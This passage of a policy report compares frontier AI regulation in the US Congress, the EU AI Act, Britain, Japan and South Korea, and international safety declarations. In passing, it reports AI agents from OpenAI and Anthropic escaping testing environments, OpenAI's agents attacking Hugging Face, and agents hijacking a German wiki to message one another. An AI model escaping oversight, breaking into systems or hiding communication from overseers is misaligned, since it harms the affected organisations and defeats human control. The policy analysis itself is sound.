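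He did not object to losing the three frontier laws, and called it "a very reasonable compromise" for Congress to replace state audits, disclosure and incident reports with stronger federal versions. He worried that the draft would also remove unrelated laws, such as those protecting children, and above all that it would block the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If models became more dangerous and Congress did not act again, the country would be left with rules designed for the models of 2026.

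The three-year limit weakens this objection, since states could have legislated again in 2029. But the draft would also have ended the authority of CAISI, the federal testing office, after three years. Congress would have faced a deadline to renew that authority, and the industry could have demanded a longer override in return. Three years is also a long time in a field where Anthropic's Mythos changed the debate in Washington within weeks.

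Bullock's argument applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, whose block on state laws never expires. The block would also begin at once, while large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. For up to a year, no American law would require a framework from companies that California already obliges to publish one. A floor would avoid both problems. Congress could instead keep a ceiling but delay it until the federal duties began and limit it to the subjects those duties covered, much as Anthropic proposed.

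Blocking the bill also leaves the country without a federal law, and Bullock warns that presidents will then keep improvising, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. State laws cannot prevent this, because a state cannot limit federal export controls. On balance, he was right to reject the June text, since the sponsors could narrow the override without losing the framework, and Trahan has begun to do so.

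### Counting votes in the next Congress

The 120th Congress meets in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers. As of 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the margins at at least 259–173 in the House, where three seats were still unsettled, and 56–44 in the Senate. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
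|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats may be able to win over four Republican senators. Josh Hawley has already sponsored a bill for compulsory evaluation of advanced models. Democrats could also change the Senate's rules by simple majority and pass a bill with no Republican votes, but Trump could still veto it. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because 11 Republican senators and 31 representatives would have to defy him.

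The assumption that Democrats would vote together is optimistic. Crowell & Moring lists proposals from within the party that range from audits to a ban on superintelligence. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and to create an independent safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator and has won a House seat, favours transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and fines. A bill mild enough to attract Republicans could lose some Democrats who want a ban.

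The override is the obvious subject of a bargain, because Trump says he wants one rulebook and the White House asked Congress in March to override burdensome state laws. Trahan's floor would leave New York's and Illinois's stricter rules in place and so invite a veto. A ceiling would please Trump but would have to pass a House that Democrats control. The trade Bullock described, in which federal duties replace only the matching state ones, looks like the most plausible compromise. The accord Trump signed in September says that it may eventually make sense to turn its terms into law, which gives him room to accept a bill.

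Sponsors could also attach frontier rules to a bill that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to do this with restrictions on chip exports, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. The budget process that Republicans used for the 2025 moratorium is less promising. It avoids the filibuster, but Senate rules restrict it to measures that mainly concern taxes and spending.

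#### Which committee would write the bill

Democrats have not agreed on which congressional committee should handle AI. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

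A select panel could produce a single proposal on a subject now divided among as many as eight House committees, and it could teach members the technical details. But select panels often cannot send bills to the floor. Unless Jeffries gave the new panel that power, the standing committees could still rewrite or ignore its work.

#### What voters asked for

According to Crowell & Moring, an exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. In an AP-NORC poll in September, a majority of Americans had said AI was developing too fast.

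These figures show strong concern but only indirect support for rules on frontier models. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so its results don't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those worried about a pandemic. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Sponsors of a frontier bill may therefore need to combine it with measures on those subjects, which would give more members a reason to vote for it but could make it as unwieldy as the June draft.

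#### What can happen without Trump's signature

A Democratic majority in either chamber can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to examine how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and to ask whether the federal testing office is still independent. The firm advises companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. Lawmakers could also use subpoenas to obtain the review framework that the White House has refused to publish, although the administration could fight them in court for months.

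States can pass their own laws, and the elections made that more likely. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. They took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If several of those states adopt frontier AI laws with different tests or deadlines, developers will have a stronger reason to accept a federal law in exchange for uniform rules.

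## How the European Union and other democracies regulate the same models

The European Union has a binding law for frontier models, the AI Act, which applies to the same OpenAI, Anthropic and Google products that no American federal statute covers. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for the most powerful general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Britain and Japan rely mostly on cooperation, and South Korea has a law with very small fines.

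### Which models the EU covers

The relevant duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and in the three American state laws. The count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

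A developer can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. H.R. 9925 grants no such power, so it would not cover a developer that reached dangerous abilities with less computation. The Commission may also adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it says in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that a review is under way.

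The developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing needs well in advance, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, so the notice may arrive before training ends.

The EU AI Act applies to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A company can avoid most of it by not offering a model in the EU, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its multimodal Llama models. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

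### The duties and the Code of Practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out what the developer of a systemic-risk model must do:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
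- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These phrases leave much undefined, such as how much testing is enough. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission released on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Signatories write a safety framework and then apply it to each model. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, the risks they assessed and their safeguards, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter because few people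 outside the companies can test a frontier model well.

The EU system is not a licensing system, because a developer that has submitted a Model Report can release its model without the AI Office's approval. It also gives the public less information than H.R. 9925 would, since the American bill would require large developers to publish their frameworks and audit summaries. The Code asks for published summaries only where they are needed to reduce risk.

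*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) replaced the requirement to report incidents "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July. If the five-day deadline applied, the company's report was due on 25 July, two days later than under H.R. 9925 and ten days earlier than under California's law.

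#### Who signed

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had about 26 signatories at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). No major Chinese developer appears on the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

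Meta's refusal does not exempt it from the Act. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This penalty is mild, and imposing it requires staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 employees at the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

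### What the Commission can do to a developer

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of the EU AI Office, each stronger than the last. The office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to comply with the law, add safeguards or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during this process, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

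The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is lower than under the EU's data protection law (4%) or its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (6%). But the Commission imposes the fine directly, so a developer cannot benefit from a lenient national regulator.

An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the detailed procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission's evaluators can ask for source code, model weights and any level of access the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what they were testing. CAISI, the American testing office, has only the access that developers agree to give it.

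In a normal case, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the file. In an urgent case, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, provided it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. In the United States, H.R. 9925 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model because it is dangerous, even if its developer had obeyed every rule. This would make a dangerous model from a compliant developer easier to stop than it is in Europe, although the Commission could more easily stop a moderately risky model whose developer ignores its duties.

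### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients, and that the Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

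By September, the summer's break-ins had changed the Commission's tone. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and reminded them that the EU could recall models (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

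OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU.

OpenAI has filed an incident report on another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

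In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not fined a frontier developer or restricted a model.

The Commission could take years to fine a developer. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against Elon Musk's X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when nobody would still be using the models concerned. Binding commitments or interim measures could change a developer's behaviour much sooner.

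### Models used only inside a company

Both companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the break-ins happened during tests. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that incidents in testing environments may therefore fall outside the Act, according to a summary on the website PYMNTS.

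Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official said the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This position is awkward because a duty to assess risks is useful before an accident, and on this reading the developer has no such duty until after one.

The Commission has better arguments in the text. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also points to a recital under which the exception for purely internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models. But a recital only helps judges interpret the law, and it may not outweigh a definition that excludes research. The Commission would have a much stronger case if one of the escaped models had already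 been on sale in Europe when the test went wrong, because the exclusion covers only research done before a model goes on sale.

Timing is another problem, because the developers' duties began in 2025 but the article on fines applied only from 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company could object that the penalty did not exist at the time. The Commission could avoid this objection by showing that the developer's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

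Suppose Corvane, the invented developer from earlier sections, uses an unreleased model for a year to write code and run experiments. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if the work is essential to a product that the company provides to others. Corvane's lawyers would argue that the work is research, and the AI Office might have to go to court to settle the question. H.R. 9925 is clearer and would be stricter than the European law on this point, because its reporting duties and emergency orders both cover internal use.

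### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain has no statute on frontier models. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful ones, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, often before release. Like CAISI, it has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

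General British law still applies, though it fits badly. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to enter a computer system knowing that the access is unauthorised. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a developer knew what its agents were doing if the developer only found out a week later.

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect by that September. The act calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance. It contains no fines, no training-compute threshold and no power to withdraw a model. Japanese companies have long tended to follow ministry guidance even when they could legally ignore it. Frontier developers are mostly American, and it is less clear that they would follow guidance that was expensive to carry out.

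South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

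The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for defying that order is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue earns $20,000 in about ten seconds. The fine therefore adds almost no pressure to comply, though the law may still work through reputation and the ministry's right to investigate.

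### Two invented models under two laws

Two invented developers, Halden and Corvane, sell their models in both Europe and the United States and have signed the EU's Code. Halden is small, with $200 million in annual revenue, and has trained a model using 5 × 10^25 operations. Corvane has revenue of about $1 billion and has trained a model using 2 × 10^26.

Halden's model is at five times the EU threshold and half the American one. Corvane's is at 20 times the EU threshold and twice the American one. The table assumes that neither company contests the EU's presumption and that Congress has passed H.R. 9925 as introduced.

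| Duty | EU, both models | H.R. 9925 (proposed), Halden | H.R. 9925 (proposed), Corvane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the regulator | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing the model will | None | Registration of the company |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | None | Published |
| Report on the model | Sent before release | None | Published by the day of deployment |
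| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None | Annual audit; no independent verification organisation |
| Incident report | Two to 15 days | None | 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | Disputed | None | Summary normally every three months |

Halden would be subject to every EU duty but no American one, and the commerce secretary could not suspend its model even in an emergency. Corvane would have to comply with both laws, but most of the work would overlap because it could use the same test results in both reports.

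The fines also affect the two companies differently. In Europe, Halden could owe €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only $6 million, and Corvane could owe $30 million. Under H.R. 9925, Corvane's fine for a single violation would reach $30 million after 30 days and keep growing. But for a developer with $65 billion in turnover, the EU maximum would be $1.95 billion. At the American bill's ordinary rate of $1 million a day, a violation would have to last more than five years to cost as much.

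The next table widens the comparison to the other democracies.

| | Trigger | Who evaluates | Incident deadline | Power to stop a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Developer and outside evaluators; AI Office if it chooses | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
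| United States, H.R. 9925 (proposed) | More than 10^26 operations (proposed) | Auditor for large developers; verification organisation for the largest (proposed) | 72 hours (proposed) | Commerce secretary, by emergency order (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order (proposed) |
| United Kingdom | None | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None | None specific to AI models | None specific to AI models |
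| Japan | None | No compulsory evaluation | None | None | None |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, with further criteria | Developer, which reports to the ministry | No fixed period | Ministry can order a violation stopped | 30 million won |

### What mutual recognition could settle

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts checks carried out under another's rules but still makes its own decision. The US Food and Drug Administration and European Union regulators already accept each other's inspections of drug factories, while each side decides for itself which drugs to approve. Most rich democracies have a similar arrangement for chemicals. If a laboratory in one country follows agreed methods, regulators in the others accept its data without requiring the experiment to be repeated.

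Governments would first agree on how to test frontier models, for example how to measure whether a model helps a beginner make a pathogen, and on who is qualified to run the tests. Corvane would then have an approved evaluator run the test once and send the signed results to Brussels, Washington and Seoul. The EU might demand a stronger safeguard while the United States demanded nothing, but both would base their decisions on the same evidence.

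Several differences between the laws are technical. Governments could agree on one form for incident reports, and a report filed by the shortest deadline would meet all the others. They could also count training operations the same way and accept each other's evaluators. An international network of government testing bodies, including those of the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, is already working on shared evaluation methods.

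The thresholds are also technical, but unless Congress changed H.R. 9925, they could match only if Europe raised its threshold to 10^26 or higher. The Commission can raise or lower its threshold, while the bill would let the American regulator only raise its own. If the two did match, neither system would cover Halden's model.

Unlike a chemical, an AI model can change after it has been tested. Its developer may update it within weeks or change the safeguards around it, so an agreement would have to define when a new version needs a new test.

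The main American review also offers no public standard that Europe could recognise. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the EU's criteria for classifying models are public, whereas the NSA's cyber benchmark and its threshold are classified. CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations either, so European officials would have to accept American conclusions without seeing the basis for them. Sharing results confidentially with allies would help, if US rules allow it.

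Other differences are about principle or legal authority, and no shared test would remove them:

- The EU counts harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. H.R. 9925 counts only mass casualties and very large property damage. An American rule against manipulative output could also conflict with the First Amendment.
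- The Commission can order changes to a model because its developer broke the law. American officials would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The EU can compel a developer to hand over a model. Britain's institute and CAISI cannot, so neither could promise Brussels a test of every important model.

Mutual recognition would save developers money and give small regulators better evidence, but it would not produce a common rule on when to stop a model.

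### American objections to EU rules as trade barriers

The Trump administration treats European digital rules as a trade problem. In February 2025 the president signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. That August, as companies signed the Code of Practice, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to join, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets.

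The American complaint has some basis. Most developers with models trained with more than 10^25 operations are American or Chinese, so the cost falls mainly on foreigners, and any fine goes into the EU's budget. Virkkunen has also said that the most important thing for Europe is to develop its own foundation models faster, to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones. A critic can easily present the safety rules as a way of slowing foreign competitors while Europe catches up.

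But the threshold applies to Mistral as it does to OpenAI, and the first requests for information also went to Chinese companies. The duties are also close to what Americans have proposed for themselves. H.R. 9925, introduced by a Republican, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than most of those in the Code, and Anthropic's framework starts at the same 10^25 operations. It is hard to call the EU's safety report protectionist when California requires a similar one. The charge of protectionism is stronger against the Digital Services Act, which regulates how platforms handle their users' speech, than against the rules for frontier models.

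The dispute can still weaken enforcement. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it risks tariffs on European cars or wine over incidents in which nobody died. If it backs down, other developers will learn that appealing to the White House is easier than complying. EU legislators have already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, until December 2027. But as Christoph explains, the Commission's proposal tied that delay to the readiness of technical standards and the system for checking compliance. The duties for frontier models stayed in place.

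The US government has a better argument about security. The Commission can demand a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Holding them would make European officials a new target for Chinese or Russian spies, and the Commission has much less experience of guarding such secrets than the NSA. Testing the model on the developer's premises would reduce the danger.

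American export law could also hinder developers from giving European evaluators a model's weights. The Commerce Department could treat the transfer as an export and require a licence. It would have a stronger legal basis for doing so than it had in June, when it restricted access to Fable 5. A developer that could not get the licence might then have to choose between a European fine for withholding the weights and an American prosecution for handing them over.

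## Attempts by democracies to agree common standards

Governments have discussed common rules for frontier AI at four global summits since 2023 and at several other meetings, but none of the resulting texts binds developers. The table shows which of seven leading governments signed the main texts.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Paris summit, February 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 (at launch) | Paris call, November 2026 |
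|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | No | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Reports differ |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Canada is the only member of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, on all four lists.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

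Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, but it created no duties for developers. The Logic reported that nearly 30 governments also agreed to set up a scientific network to monitor the field.

In Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies went further by agreeing that the next summit would define risk thresholds that required international action, according to TVC News. One threshold might have been the point at which a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Each government could then have written the same threshold into its own law.

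The Paris summit of February 2025 defined no thresholds. Its final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), covers digital divides, open models, jobs and energy use. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, researchers who wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city. Anthropic called the event a "missed opportunity".

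Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris AI summit agreement (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided questions of national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned that over-regulation could hold the industry back (ITPro, *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). A stronger text might have won over Britain, but it would have pushed the United States further away.

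The names of the summits reflect the same change of subject. Bletchley Park hosted a Safety Summit, Paris an Action Summit, and New Delhi, in February 2026, an Impact Summit. President Emmanuel Macron of France began his speech in New Delhi with a Mumbai street vendor who could not open a bank account ten years earlier but now took digital payments, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026).

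### What the network of institutes has produced

Technical cooperation continued with less publicity. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government testing bodies, launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

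The members have run several joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same open-weight Meta model for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. Another group then tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and found that the strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. A later exercise tested agents for risks including leaking sensitive data and helping with fraud.

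The language test is a good argument for the network, because a laboratory that tests mainly in English could easily miss that a safeguard fails in Swahili. But the institutes could download the models for those first two exercises without anyone's permission. The institutes have not yet shown that ten governments can jointly test an unreleased frontier model, which would require the developer's consent and probably the US government's.

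Members also work together in pairs. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* records an agreement to deepen the links between the two countries' institutes. Australia and Canada signed a memorandum after leading the network's work on AI-generated content. Australia had been a founding member of the network of institutes for more than a year but had no institute of its own. When it announced the memorandum, the Australian Government said it would set one up in the first half of 2026.

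### The G7 lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026, five days after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, G7 leaders had a closed-door lunch with AI executives in Evian, France. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI.

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) relays what CNBC's source heard. Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, to exclude China, and to work together against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman asked for a forum, closer to a conventional standards body, that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of risks and give countries a place to cooperate.

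Under structured access, a government or developer decides who may use a model and for what. Amodei's coalition could offer its members early access to the best models and a supply of chips in return for following common rules, a much stronger incentive than any summit declaration contains. PYMNTS compared the idea to a NATO for AI.

The executives did not control the access they were offering, as the shutdown of Anthropic's models had just shown. A promise of access from Amodei would be worth little to a British hospital unless the US government also limited its own power to withdraw the model, for example by agreeing to give allies notice and a hearing first.

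Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed at the lunch that the United States could take the lead on standards. Macron called the same day for stronger international regulation, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). Nobody signed anything, and no coalition had formed by November, when Macron brought some of the same people together again.

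### The call of 21 September

The next attempt came from two small countries. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched their appeal at the United Nations in New York, two months after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) fits on one page and makes three requests:

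- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation;
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

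Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed, so the initiative was not limited to democracies. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

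The leaders who signed accepted no duties. They asked companies for mandatory testing, but only governments can make a test mandatory for all companies, and the leaders did not promise to pass such a law at home. EU members already have a law that requires evaluation, but Canada and Australia did not offer to follow.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can count uranium and seal a storeroom because governments have signed agreements that let them in. The leaders left open how an AI inspectorate would gain similar access and what it would check. It could count the chips in a data centre, but model weights would be much harder to track because anyone with access can copy them.

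Suppose a test showed that a model in a California laboratory had passed the threshold for help with biological weapons. The institution would have to learn of the result, confirm it and call a meeting. It could do this only if the developer handed over the test with the US government's permission. Unless the states at the meeting had already agreed what to do, they would spend the first weeks arguing about it.

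President Trump answered the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). That week his government also agreed to a separate AI dialogue with China.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the proposed institution, saying that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). On the day of the launch, a UN panel of independent scientists published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call.

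### The Paris call of 9 November

Macron's meeting in November had about 50 participants, in Paris and online. According to the French presidency, the signed text, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", was the first of these declarations to include commitments from companies as well as governments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they promised.

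| Who | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers | Build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks; publish results that are not sensitive, in a standard format, in one public repository; strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents |
| Developers | Disclose known capabilities, limits and risks; let qualified independent experts evaluate models; have a way to interrupt a model's operation; strengthen internal oversight |
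| Governments | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers; clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders |

The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would build on the work of the network of institutes, giving it a more important role than it has had so far.

The six countries that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing Carney's office, lists ten companies as signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also signed. BetaKit noted that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not.

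Several governments took part in the meeting without appearing on that list. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined online, according to AWP's *KI-Risiken*. So did British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who offered the help of the UK AI Security Institute and plans to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the governments that endorsed the text, but the list from Carney's office does not. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

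Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris text and the White House accord of September. Microsoft signed only the Paris text, while Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the accord. The difference matters because the accord requires no public reporting. Outsiders could learn even more from the Paris repository than from the EU's Code of Practice.

How much the repository contains will depend on who decides which results are sensitive. A developer has good reason to withhold the prompts that made its model describe a pathogen, but much less reason to withhold the fact that the model failed the test, even though that is the result it would least like to publish. The signatories could settle this by agreeing that everyone publishes each test's name and date and whether the model passed.

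Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and he is right that a company could ignore the text without legal consequences. The text is still useful in practice because governments and companies have now agreed on a list of things to build, and outsiders can check whether a repository or a whistleblower channel exists.

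### Why no common rule has followed

The absence of the United States is the largest obstacle, because most frontier developers are American and no other government has the same power over them. Some cooperation is still possible, since American companies signed in Paris without their government and already follow European rules to sell in Europe. But Washington can make cooperation harder, as its threats over European digital fines showed, and it can forbid a developer from sharing a model at all.

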